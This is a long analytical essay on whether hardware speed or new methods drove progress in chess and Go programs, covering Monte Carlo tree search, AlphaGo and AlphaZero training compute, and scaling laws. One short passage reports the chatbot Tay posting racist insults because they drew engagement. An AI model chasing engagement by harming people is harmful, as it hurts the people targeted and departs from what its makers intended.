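| A | 4 / 9 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 1.31 |
| B | 2 / 6 | 0.33 | 1.06 | 1.40 |
| C | 14 / 15 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.61 |

The next playout goes to C. Move B ranks above A despite its lower winning rate, because B's rate rests on six playouts and A's on nine, which makes B's weaker evidence. If C keeps winning at about the same rate, B will get another try after about 13 more playouts.

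Estimating a move's winning rate to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 playouts, so doing this for each of 250 moves would take 2.5 million. UCT needs far fewer because it spends most of its playouts on the few moves that might be best.

Crazy Stone instead gave each move playouts according to its estimated chance of being better than the current favourite. Coulom also measured how best to pass values up the tree. After 128 playouts from a position, the value of the best-looking move was 37 points too high on average, while the average of all playouts was 3 points too low. After 262,144 playouts, both errors were below one point. A program should therefore use the average early on, and can later move towards the value of the best-looking move. UCT makes this shift automatically, because the best move's playouts gradually make up more of the average.

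MoGo was the first Go program to use UCT. Yizao Wang began it during an internship with Sylvain Gelly, Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud, according to computer-go.info. Wang and Gelly (2007), in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, report that the first version, with almost purely random playouts, reached a rating of 1647 on a 9×9 server. Within months MoGo was close to 2200 and ranked first of 142 programs. They credit much of the gain to playouts in which each side tends to answer the last move nearby, using patterns of 3×3 points. The same patterns helped less when the program searched the whole board for them.

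That is a rise of about 550 points. At 100 points per doubling of speed, getting the same rise from hardware alone would have required a machine about 45 times as fast. Some of the gain may have come from better hardware, since programmers ran their own machines, but a few months of work on playouts and search clearly added more strength than several years of faster processors would have.

The full 19×19 board needed further ideas. In 2006 Coulom doubted that searching the whole board with one tree was reasonable. He later had a program learn from 652 game records which local patterns strong players choose, and *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* reports that this brought a 19×19 Monte Carlo program level with the strongest classical ones. In *Achieving Master Level Play in 9 x 9 Computer Go*, Gelly and Silver (2008) offered two remedies for UCT's lack of information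 about a position it has just reached. One of them, UCT-RAVE, shares results between positions by using a move's results whenever it appeared later in a playout. Brügmann had used this trick in 1993, and UCT-RAVE applied it inside a tree.

### Strength per doubling with a tree

Coulom's first results already suggested that the new method could use extra time. Crazy Stone won 25% of its games against GNU Go with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 and 36% with 16. That is a gain of about 90 rating points over two doublings, but with 100 games per match the margin of error is over 100 points. (The paper labels its margins of 4 to 5 percentage points as 95% intervals, but they are single standard errors, about half as wide.)

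Don Dailey, who also wrote chess programs, ran larger tests with his Go program Lazarus, which used UCT and patterned playouts. He played it against GNU Go, whose rating he fixed at 2000, and repeatedly doubled Lazarus's playouts per move, from about 1,000 to a million. The table shows every second doubling.

| Playouts per move | Rating on 7×7 | Rating on 9×9 | Score against GNU Go on 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|
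| 1,000 | 1377 | 1411 | 2% |
| 4,000 | 1762 | 1730 | 18% |
| 16,000 | 2005 | 1968 | 45% |
| 64,000 | 2155 | 2140 | 69% |
| 256,000 | 2246 | 2309 | 86% |

Most of these scores come from 40 to 60 games, but the last 9×9 score comes from only 14. On the 7×7 board the gain fell from 193 points per doubling at the start to 45 at the end. On 9×9 it fell from 160 to about 85. Scores on the smaller board probably reached a ceiling, since Lazarus with 32,000 playouts or more never lost there as Black. On the full board Dailey matched each version only with its neighbours, starting at 1,024 playouts. A version rarely lost to the one with half as many playouts. He saw a hint that gains were shrinking at the highest playout counts, but stopped because the games took too much computer time.

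Larger boards also leave more room for search in other games. Cauwet and colleagues tested a tree-search program for Chinese Dark Chess, which is played with hidden pieces. Increasing the program's simulations from 5,000 to 25,000 improved it by 36 points on the ordinary 4×8 board and by 70 on a double-sized one.

In a 2008 study run by Dailey on many volunteers' computers, MoGo and a weaker program, FatMan, played at a series of levels, each with twice the playouts of the one below. At the lowest level, FatMan needed 1,024 playouts to roughly match MoGo with 64. MoGo's better playouts and search were therefore worth four doublings in playouts, though not necessarily in time, since a more careful playout takes longer.

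Over nine doublings, MoGo's rating in the study rose from 688 to 2470, or 198 points per doubling. Dailey compared this with ratings based only on games against GNU Go, which rose from 1004 to 2319, or 146 points per doubling. The mixed pool of MoGo and FatMan versions thus overstated the gain by about a third, although some of the difference arose because the two sets of games used different versions of GNU Go. In Österlund's chess test, matches between copies of the same program overstated the gain from doubling by only a seventh. On either measure, MoGo gained about half as much per doubling over the last four doublings as over the first five. Against GNU Go, the last four added 90 points each.

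According to Grace's summary of this study and a later one on the program Pachi, a sixfold speedup adds about 260 points in the middle of the range and considerably less beyond it. Six is 2.58 doublings, so the mid-range gain is about 100 points per doubling, the same as Newborn's old rule for chess. *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?* gives a rough reason to expect a similar pattern in both games: search trees grow exponentially with depth, so each doubling of time might be expected to add a constant amount of strength, although published results for Monte Carlo tree search are mixed.

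Grace also suggests that hardware could account for around half of all progress in Go, which is plausible for the years after 2006. If speed doubled every two years and each doubling added 100 points, hardware alone would have added about 50 points a year, while Thompson and colleagues put the long-run rise in Go ratings at 84 points a year. But the estimate applies gains measured in tree-search programs to three decades, most of which came before tree search. For example, a GNU Go that finished its games in 22 seconds could not have gained 100 points from each doubling.

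Adding processors increased playing strength less than these figures suggest. Playouts without a tree are easy to divide among processors because none depends on another, which is why Brügmann had recommended his method for parallel computers. In a tree search, each selection depends on the results of earlier playouts. If a hundred processors select at the same moment, they use the same records and tend to explore the same branch. Processors that share fast memory can get each other's results quickly. In the Pachi experiments, clusters without such memory gained less strength from the same number of playouts, and every configuration showed diminishing returns.

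The new programs still had a lot of room to improve. Cauwet and colleagues compare Go and chess by the longest ladder of players in which each beats the next 60% of the time. They estimate at least 40 rungs for full-board Go, compared with 16 for chess and 14 for 9×9 Go. Each rung is worth about 70 rating points.

In March 2008 MoGo won one of three even games on the 9×9 board against Catalin Taranu, a professional, but lost to him on the full board despite a nine-stone handicap. A later version beat him with a seven-stone handicap in 2010. According to Wikipedia's history of computer Go, the program Zen, running on 26 processor cores, reached 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, on a public server in 2011, and in 2012 it beat the veteran professional Masaki Takemiya with a five-stone handicap. If the handicap had kept shrinking by about one stone a year, programs would have played professionals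 evenly around 2017, but few people expected that trend to continue. Plaat writes that programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, and that before AlphaGo's victories experts thought grandmaster play was at least ten years away.

### The Go regression

The same line-fitting that gave hardware nearly all the credit in chess gives a less tidy result for Go.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
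| Programs or results in the sample | 31 | 104 |
| Rating points per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Variation in ratings explained | 88% | 49% |
| Typical distance from the line, in rating points | 180 | 396 |

Thompson and colleagues find almost the same slope in both games, but individual Go programs lie much further from the line. Their typical distance from it is 396 points, which equals the effect of a 40-fold change in hardware. In chess, the typical distance equals the effect of a five- to sixfold change.

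A change of method in 2006 would scatter the points, because programs on similar machines before and after it would have very different ratings. Other differences between the Go and chess samples would also add scatter, so the unexplained 51% may not all be the contribution of ideas. For Go, Thompson and colleagues worked out many ratings from an opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones, which is less accurate than a long series of even games. They also measured computing power for Go in arithmetic operations per second, while their chess unit, positions searched per second, already includes some of the software's contribution.

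The equal slopes don't show that faster hardware improved play equally in both games either, because both lines also reflect software progress from the same years. In Go, that progress includes Monte Carlo tree search and, at the top end, AlphaGo and its successors. The amount of computing is uncertain too. The paper reports both a hundred-billion-fold rise since 1990 and a doubling every year, but 27 yearly doublings give a factor of only about 130 million.

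### What a 1993 machine could have done

Brügmann published the idea of judging moves by playing random games 13 years before Crazy Stone. We can roughly estimate what would have happened if he had also thought of combining those games with a search tree.

*Monte Carlo Go* reports that several hundred random 9×9 games took about a minute on the 286 PC used to develop Gobble, and a few seconds on an IBM workstation. If "several hundred" means 500 and "a few seconds" means three to five, the PC ran about 8 playouts a second and the workstation 100 to 170. The next table assumes 30 seconds per move, about 18 minutes for one side's moves in a 9×9 game, and shows how Lazarus scored with a similar number of playouts. The last row uses the speeds of Olga and Oleg.

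| Machine | Playouts in 30 seconds | Lazarus's score against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 286 PC | 250 | Below 2% |
| IBM workstation, 1993 | 3,000 to 5,000 | About 18% |
| Thirty such workstations | 90,000 to 150,000 | 70% to 85% |
| 2 GHz PC, 2003 | 210,000 to 300,000 | About 86% |

Brügmann would have seen no encouraging results on his own PC. On the workstation, his program would have won about one game in six against a version of GNU Go released more than a decade later. Go programs improved by about a stone a year in the meantime, so his program might well have matched the best programs of 1993 on the 9×9 board. Thirty workstations would have beaten the same version of GNU Go comfortably, if running in parallel had lost little efficiency. Deep Blue had thirty IBM workstation nodes, not counting its chess chips, so IBM had the hardware for strong 9×9 Go in the 1990s, although nobody had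 written the program.

These figures somewhat overstate the old machines' strength, because Lazarus used patterned playouts and Brügmann's timings are for nearly random ones. If patterns made each playout three times as slow, the workstation would have managed 1,000 to 1,700 playouts per move and won perhaps 5% of its games. That is still far better than the tree-free method. Oleg lost to GNU Go by an average of 31.5 points a game, which suggests that it won about 2% of the time, even though it played an older version of GNU Go and ran on a machine at least 60 times as fast as the workstation.

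The case for hardware is that slow machines kept Brügmann from reaching tree search. He described higher-order versions of his method, which would record how well a move did after a particular earlier move, and noted that with enough such records the method becomes a full tree search. He put them off because more records require more playouts to fill them, and he could run only a few hundred. He also suggested using patterns within the random games, as MoGo later did, if a program could match them fast enough. He set this idea aside for lack of speed too, and versions of both ideas were among the main improvements of 2006.

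Slow machines also made it harder to find out what worked. Brügmann judged Gobble by twenty games. Coulom ran 524,288 playouts from each of 1,500 positions to tune how Crazy Stone passed values up its tree, and he repeated this a few times. One round of 786 million playouts would have taken the 1993 workstation two to three months and a 2003 PC about a day.

But UCT doesn't need that tuning. It has one constant to set, and a 100-game match at 30 seconds a move would have taken the workstation little more than a day. The gambling rule behind UCT appeared only in 2002, but mathematicians had studied the gambler's problem for decades. A cruder rule would probably have been enough to show that the tree helped. Brügmann's reason for waiting was also partly mistaken. He expected a tree to need far more playouts because he pictured collecting statistics on every combination of moves, while UCT collects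 them mainly for the good ones.

Researchers' training may have mattered as much as the speed of their computers. Plaat recalls that generations of game programmers, including himself, had grown up with minimax, whose central principle is to check every move. A search that samples moves at random and skips some by design looked wrong to them.

Faster hardware alone was not enough to show that the method was worthwhile. A PC of 2003 ran playouts about a thousand times as fast as Brügmann's 286, yet Oleg still lost heavily to GNU Go. Bouzy and Helmstetter cited the growing power of computers as a reason to take the approach seriously, so faster machines helped revive interest. The computers of 2003 were already fast enough for a strong 9×9 program, but it took another three years for someone to find the right way to grow the search tree.

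Combining these results gives a rough 9×9 Go version of the comparison between old and new programs on old and new machines. The ratings use Dailey's scale, which sets GNU Go at 2000, and treat the two versions of GNU Go as equally strong.

| | 10,000 playouts | 100,000 playouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random playouts, no tree (Oleg) | 1300 | 1360 |
| Tree and patterned playouts (Lazarus) | 1930 | 2230 |

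A tenfold increase in playouts adds 60 points without tree search and 300 with it. That difference, the interaction, is 240 points, compared with an average of about 10 in the Swedish chess ratings. Hardware accounts for 6% of the total gain if the playouts increase first and 32% if tree search is added first. The individual ratings could easily be wrong by 100 points or more, and Lazarus's playouts took longer than Oleg's. Even so, hardware and method were plainly complements in Go, and hardware accounts for less than half of the gain in either order.

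Slow hardware explains more of the delay on the full board. One Go programmer found that a tree-search program needed about 32 times as much time per move on 19×19 as on 9×9 to keep the same winning rate against GNU Go. At that rate, 30 seconds of the 1993 workstation's time on the full board would have been equivalent to about one second on the small board, or 100 to 170 playouts, and the program would have lost every game. Playouts became 40 to 100 times faster between 1993 and 2003, so sometime between 2001 and 2003 a single affordable machine could probably have played as well on the full board as the workstation could have on the small one. By this estimate, the missing method delayed Go programs by about 13 years on the 9×9 board, but by only three to five years on the standard 19×19 board.

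## Programs that learn: training compute and search compute

Go programs reached a strong amateur level with tree search and surpassed the best professionals with neural networks. A neural network is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program makes small changes to the weights until the network's output fits a large set of examples. In a game program, a network can serve as the evaluation function or predict which moves are worth searching.

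Most earlier programs did nearly all their computing while choosing a move. Researchers call this search compute. A program with a neural network also needs training compute, which its makers use before the program competes, usually on much bigger machines.

Programs that learn reopen the argument over whether speed or knowledge matters more. Berliner expected good evaluation to come from human insight into chess. If it can come from computation instead, slow hardware may have limited the knowledge in programs as well as the depth of their search.

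### AlphaGo's networks

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo. (This is David Silver, not the Silver who ran Komodo on a phone.) A policy network learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong players on a Go server. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. A copy of the network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy played 30 million games, and a value network learned from one position in each game to estimate who was winning. The training took about four weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), which are well suited to the arithmetic of neural networks.

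The value network shows how computation done in training can reduce the computation needed during play. AlphaGo could have judged a position by having the policy network play it out to the end many times. A single pass through the value network was nearly as accurate and took 15,000 times less computation. DeepMind had already done the heavy computation, in those 30 million games, and did not have to repeat it for each new position.

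Silver and colleagues rated versions of the program with different combinations of its parts, running each on one machine at five seconds per move. When they removed the policy network, they replaced it with a simpler predictor based on patterns.

| Evaluation | Without the policy network | With the policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Playouts only | 1457 | 2416 |
| Value network only | 1655 | 2177 |
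| Both | 2077 | 2890 |

Crazy Stone was rated 1929 on the same scale. The policy network without search was rated 1517, so search and evaluation together added almost 1,400 points.

A better network can also make the program weaker if the network takes longer to run. Averaging a policy network's predictions over eight rotated and reflected copies of each position raised its score against a reference network from 67% to 69% when neither used search. But averaging also increased the time per prediction from 7 to 55 milliseconds, and AlphaGo's score fell from 55% to 5% when it used the averaged predictions in its search.

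Increasing the hardware AlphaGo used during play from 8 GPUs to 280, with CPUs added in about the same proportion, raised its Elo rating from 2890 to 3168. The gain was 54 points per doubling, net of the losses from spreading one search tree over many machines. A version with 176 GPUs beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it improved. At every move of a self-play game, the program ran a tree search guided by its current network. The search usually found a better move than the network's own first choice. Training then adjusted the network to agree more closely with the search and with the result of the game, and the next search started from the better network. For each position,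 training reduced the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π·log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's forecast of it, so the first term is large when the forecast is wrong. In the second term, π is the probability that the search gave to each move and p is the network's prediction of it, so the term shrinks as p approaches π. The last term keeps the weights θ small. After enough rounds, a single pass through the network gives an answer that once took a search of 1,600 simulations.

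| Player | Playing hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | One pass per move | 3,055 |

TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. Without search, the network came within 100 points of the program that had beaten Fan Hui on 176 GPUs. Search added 2,130 points. At the speeds in the paper, five seconds allowed between 10,000 and 20,000 simulations, so the gain averages 150 to 160 points per doubling. Most of it presumably came from the early doublings. These ratings come largely from games between programs, so the gaps may be too wide.

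Training compute was only part of the reason ratings rose while the playing hardware shrank. DeepMind trained four networks of different designs on the same self-play games and gave each the same thinking time. Residual connections, which let a signal skip some layers and make very deep networks trainable, added over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. At 54 points per doubling, gaining those 1,200 points from playing hardware would have taken about 22 doublings. Ideas therefore also mattered a great deal in the learning era, once there was enough computing power to train the networks.

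### AlphaZero and Stockfish

In 2017 DeepMind applied nearly the same program, called AlphaZero, to chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours on 5,000 TPUs and surpassed Stockfish 8 after four hours. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, a lead of 100 rating points. Stockfish ran on 64 threads but had a transposition table of only one gigabyte, which is small for a search of about four billion positions per move, so the match may have somewhat overstated AlphaZero's advantage.

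AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching almost 900 times fewer positions, 80,000 a second against 70 million. But it did something like a thousand times as much arithmetic, on chips built for it. Its network needed about 2.9 billion arithmetic operations per position, if it had the same 20-block design as the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero. That comes to 2.3 × 10^14 operations a second, while 64 threads of an ordinary processor execute a few hundred billion instructions a second.

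AlphaZero gained more from longer thinking than Stockfish did, which Silver and colleagues took as evidence against the common belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. They suggest that a network occasionally makes large errors, and that alpha-beta carries the largest of these up to the root, while Monte Carlo tree search averages over them. Bouzy and Helmstetter had encountered much the same problem when they applied minimax to averaged playouts.

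### How much search does training replace?

A training run on 5,000 TPUs is too expensive to repeat at a hundred different sizes. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) therefore applied the AlphaZero method to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons. Hex has no draws, its rules are the same on any size of board, and perfect play is known on small boards. Jones trained programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using at most about 10^17 operations for each program, about 1/80,000 of what AlphaZero needed for chess.

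On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute stayed near random play at first, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. The rate at which ratings rose with compute did not depend on board size, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) also notes, so experiments on small boards could predict the results of experiments on larger boards, which needed more compute.

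Five hundred points per tenfold increase is 150 per doubling, about twice what most chess programs gained from a doubling of search. The plateau is also easier to interpret than in chess. There are no draws to compress the ratings, and the programs stopped improving because their play could not get any better.

Jones then varied the amount of search during play. With ten times as much training, the program needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play at the same strength, down to the minimum of one simulation per move. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) refitted the results for one of these networks, which Jones had trained with 64 simulations per move, using a formula that allows the curve to bend. The formula accurately predicted the strength of longer searches from that of shorter ones. Each simulation took about 4 million operations, hundreds of times fewer than one of AlphaZero's.

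Whether it is worth training a program more so that it can search less depends on how many games it will play. Suppose Jones's rate held for AlphaZero in chess. By the estimate below, its training took about 8 × 10^21 operations, so ten times as much would take an extra 7 × 10^22. A one-minute move takes 1.4 × 10^16 operations, and the better network would cut that to a fifteenth. The savings would equal the extra training after about 5.7 million moves, or 140,000 games. Search was therefore the more efficient use of computing power for IBM, which wanted to win one six-game match, but training is more efficient for an engine that thousands of people download.

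The rate at which training adds strength differs between games, or perhaps between network designs. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained more than 2,000 programs to play Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and must rotate a quarter of the board after each move. In both games, the odds of winning grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.55, or 66 rating points per doubling of compute, although Connect Four has at most 7 legal moves per position and Pentago has up to 288. Jones's results imply a higher power, about 1.3.

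Neumann and Gros don't know why the figures differ so much. One of their guesses is that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider, while they only widened theirs. If so, this design choice more than doubled the strength gained from each doubling of compute. In Connect Four, the straight line again continued until the programs were within about 10 points of a perfect player.

Neumann and Gros also found the best network size for each compute budget. It grew as compute to the power 0.62, so with ten times the compute, the best network was about four times as large. It was best to stop training long before the network had finished improving. By this rule, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small. But the rule comes from much smaller games and a different kind of network, and DeepMind had a good reason to keep its networks small, since smaller networks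 run faster during play. When Neumann and Gros gave every program the same search compute per move, larger networks ran fewer simulations. Size then helped less, and the largest networks fell below the trend.

### Chess networks on ordinary processors

Stockfish's developers, unlike AlphaZero's, chose a network small enough to run on an ordinary processor. They introduced it in version 12, in 2020, using a design that Yu Nasu had published two years earlier for shogi, or Japanese chess. Nearly all of its roughly 10 million weights are in the first layer, whose inputs record which piece stands on which square relative to the king. A move changes only a few of those inputs, so the engine can update this layer with little computation. The remaining layers take fewer than 20,000 multiplications, compared with about 1.5 billion for AlphaZero's network.

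Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search when it adopted neural-network evaluation, and it still evaluates about a million positions a second on one thread. A network can therefore work well without a search that averages over its errors. The first networks learned from positions that Stockfish had scored with its own searches, and later ones also learned from games by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. A user's laptop thus benefits from a very large amount of computing done beforehand on other people's machines. By version 16.1, in 2024, the developers had removed the handwritten evaluation.

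Some chess networks now play well without search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network with 270 million weights to imitate Stockfish's evaluations of moves from 10 million games. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the server Lichess, where ratings run higher than the international federation's. Stockfish had produced the 15 billion evaluations by searching for a twentieth of a second on each, which took 24 years of processor time in total.

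Few good measurements exist of how much strength a program with a learned evaluation gains when its search is doubled. Stockfish 14, which already used a neural network, gained 21 to 61 Elo points per doubling in its developers' tests. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026), a hobbyist study posted on a computer chess forum, reported a similar gain for a different kind of program, which combines a network of 3.45 million weights with Monte Carlo tree search.

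| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 2448 | – |
| 800 | 2734 | 286 |
| 1,600 | 2780 | 46 |
| 3,200 | 2839 | 59 |
| 6,400 | 2903 | 64 |
| 12,800 | 2967 | 64 |

Alsakka puts the gain at about 55 points per doubling and sees no sign of a slowdown. But the individual ratings have margins of 76 to 115 points, so the average over the four doublings could be anywhere from about 25 to 90, and a moderate slowdown would not be detectable. The same study illustrates the risk. A modified search seemed nearly five times as fast at equal strength, until thousands of direct games showed that it was about 200 points weaker with the same number of simulations.

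In the same study, training on eight times as many positions added about 90 points, or 30 per doubling, and a network up to twice as large added no measurable strength. Extra compute was better used for search in this program, at least while only its owner ran it and it played few games.

### Could a 1990s machine have trained them?

The papers give enough detail for a rough estimate of the training compute. For AlphaZero in chess, a typical game lasts about 80 moves, counting both sides, and the program ran 800 simulations for each:

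44 million games × 80 moves × 800 simulations × 2.9 billion operations ≈ 8 × 10^21.

As a check, 5,000 TPUs at their peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second could have done at most 1.5 × 10^22 operations in nine hours. The next table applies the same method to the Go programs and compares the totals with ASCI Red, a US government supercomputer that was the world's fastest in 1997, at about a trillion operations a second.

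| Program | Training operations | Time on ASCI Red |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | 7 × 10^19 | 2 years |
| AlphaZero, chess | 8 × 10^21 | 260 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 2 × 10^22 | 600 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 2 × 10^23 | 7,000 years |

The estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, which hardly matters for the last three rows. Nobody could have trained AlphaZero in the 1990s, even if they had known all the ideas behind it. By 2008, when the fastest supercomputer reached a thousand trillion operations a second, the chess run would have taken about three months, though no owner of such a machine was likely to use it that way for so long.

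Beating Kasparov would have taken less training than matching AlphaZero, which was perhaps 600 points stronger than he was. At Jones's rate of 500 points per tenfold increase in training, a program 600 points weaker than AlphaZero needs 16 times less training compute, which would have taken ASCI Red 16 years. At the rate of 220 points that Neumann and Gros found, the program needs about 500 times less, which would have taken six months. Both times are too low because they apply only to a machine that could search as much as AlphaZero did during play, and ASCI Red would have managed only about 350 positions a second.

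The hardware of 1997 was a smaller obstacle to running AlphaZero than to training it. Given the trained weights, Deep Blue's workstations could have run the program. Without counting the chess chips, they ran about 11 billion operations a second on the standard supercomputer benchmark, enough for about 700 evaluations by AlphaZero's network in three minutes. That is close to the 800 simulations per move that AlphaZero used in training.

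NeuroChess, a learning program of 1995, won 13% of its games against GNU Chess when searching two plies. KnightCap later reached master level, but it relied on handwritten features and started from human values for the pieces. Plaat recalls that until GPUs became powerful enough in the 2010s, researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games, and that many students' theses had confirmed this. Backgammon was an exception, since Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon had reached master level through self-play by the mid-1990s. Learning by self-play was therefore a known idea, and it worked in a game that needed little computing.

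Self-play is still hard to do with limited computing power. Alsakka tried several forms of it on two desktop computers, each with a graphics processor about twenty times as fast as ASCI Red, but none improved the network beyond what it had already learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

Berliner was right that better evaluation was worth a great deal, and AlphaZero is stronger evidence for this knowledge view than anything available in 1990. But AlphaZero's evaluation came from about 10^22 training operations rather than from a chess master, so computing power also limited the quality of evaluation, at least when the evaluation was learned this way.

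The hardware to train a small network like Stockfish's existed by 1997, but no one had yet designed such a network. Deep Blue could have scored a billion training positions in 14 hours, searching 10,000 positions for each. Its workstations could then have passed the data through the network fifty times in about a week.

On a PC of 1997, however, the 20,000 multiplications per position needed for such a network would have made the search perhaps 5 to 20 times slower. That would have lowered the program's rating by about 140 to 260 points, at 60 points per doubling of speed. Deep Blue's chips could not have run the network at all without a redesign. The network would also have learned from much weaker searches than today's, including their mistakes about long-term weaknesses. It might still have evaluated positions well enough to make up for the lost speed, but nobody has tested this on a machine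 of the period.

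## How far the lesson from games extends

Moravec and Sutton both treated games as evidence about AI in general. Getting from chess and Go to a claim about the whole field takes three premises:

1. In chess and Go, computing power set the pace of progress.
2. Other problems share the features that let game programs turn speed into strength.
3. For those problems, researchers already know a method that can use the speed, or will find one soon after the machines arrive.

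If all three hold, the price of computing is a good guide to when AI will be able to do a given task. The premise about chess and Go is only partly true. Hardware accounts for somewhere between a quarter and three quarters of the progress in chess, and machines of the early 1990s could have run a method for 9×9 Go that had not yet been invented.

Extra speed may not improve play equally in all board games. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reported that the gain from each additional ply shrank visibly in Othello and checkers but not in chess. Heinz later found this contrast unproven. Solved endings would explain a decline in checkers. By 1994 the Chinook team had worked out the results of endings with up to eight pieces, and captures soon bring a game within reach of them. A deep search then leaves the program perhaps 10 to 20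 moves on which it can go wrong, so another doubling of speed has few errors left to correct.

### What games have that other problems lack

Five features of chess and Go let a program make use of a faster machine.

| Feature | What it lets a faster machine do | A problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules that take little time to apply | Look ahead through millions of positions without error | A business negotiation, where each side hides what it would accept |
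| A perfect simulator | Practise under the same conditions as the real game | Screwing on a bottle cap with a robot arm |
| An unambiguous result | Tell good play from bad without a human judge | Driving, where speed, law and safety can conflict |
| No need for outside data | Produce its own training examples | Medical diagnosis, which needs records of real patients |
| A method that improves smoothly with more computing | Turn each doubling into strength | Go before 2006 |

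Several of these examples come from Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), in which Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms at Berkeley, points out that all the famous game results came from settings a computer can simulate perfectly. A robot arm can learn the basics in simulation, but simulated physics misses the details of touching a surface. The arm must therefore also practise on real objects, such as bottle caps, and a faster processor doesn't make them turn any faster.

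More computing power can make results worse when a system has the wrong goal. Microsoft built the chatbot Tay in 2016 to engage people on Twitter. Tay began posting racist insults because they drew engagement, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. A more powerful system with the same goal might have started posting them sooner.

Computers can do well at a problem that lacks one of the features. Poker players can't see each other's cards, but in January 2017 the program Libratus finished a 20-day match $1.7 million ahead of four professionals. Medicine is harder because it lacks several of the features. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but six years later its successor was struggling to plan cancer treatments. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes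 a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but far worse in hospitals. The maker had no simulated hospital in which to test the tool.

Finding a suitable method can be a problem even within games. After AlphaGo's success, a post in Communications of the ACM noted that Monte Carlo tree search was known to be unusually effective in Go, and doubted that AlphaGo's design would carry over to other board games. With AlphaZero, it soon carried over to chess and shogi. The post also noted that DeepMind's Atari program was unimpressive on about a quarter of the video games it tried, and speculated that the program explored only by making small random changes to what it already did. If a game gives no reward until the player has completed a long sequence of correct actions, such a program may never earn a reward to learn from.

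The essay *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025) argues the opposite, that Go is difficult in many of the same ways as robotics, self-driving cars, theorem proving and compilers, because all of them have a vast number of possible solutions and some fuzziness in what counts as a good one. This seems right for theorem proving and compilers, where a computer can check a proof or time a compiled program. It is less convincing for self-driving cars. A Go position is hard to judge halfway through the game, but anyone can count the score at the end, and driving has no clear equivalent of that score.

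### Weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues also ran their regressions on three practical problems. The two right-hand columns show their stricter check, which uses changes instead of levels.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase in computing | Variation explained | Gain in the stricter check | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 93 | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 209 | 24% |
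| Weather, 3 days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 0.21 | 37% |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | 0.30°F less error | 73% | 0.17 | 3% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 7.5 | 95% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 22 | 18% |

Weather forecasting is the closest of the three to chess. Forecasters know the physical equations, they find out within days whether they were right, and they have a standard way to use a bigger machine, which is to divide the atmosphere into smaller boxes. Halving the length, width and height of the boxes takes eight times the computing power, much as searching one ply deeper takes a classical chess engine about six times as much.

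Between 1972 and 2017, the average error of the US government's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F to 3.0°F. At the paper's average growth rate, computing power rose about a hundred-million-fold over that period. In the main regression, that growth accounts for 2.7°F of the 2.8°F improvement. In the stricter check, it would account for 1.7°F, with a 95% range of roughly 0.6°F to 2.8°F. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the effect in the stricter check is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

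Forecasts also improved for reasons other than computing. They draw on thousands of ships and surface stations and about 230 satellites, and most of the satellites went up after 1972. A fairer test would run the same forecasting program for two hours instead of one, which would apply Ken Thompson's Belle experiment to weather. Neil Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on tests of this kind, which they say US forecasters run, but they don't give the results.

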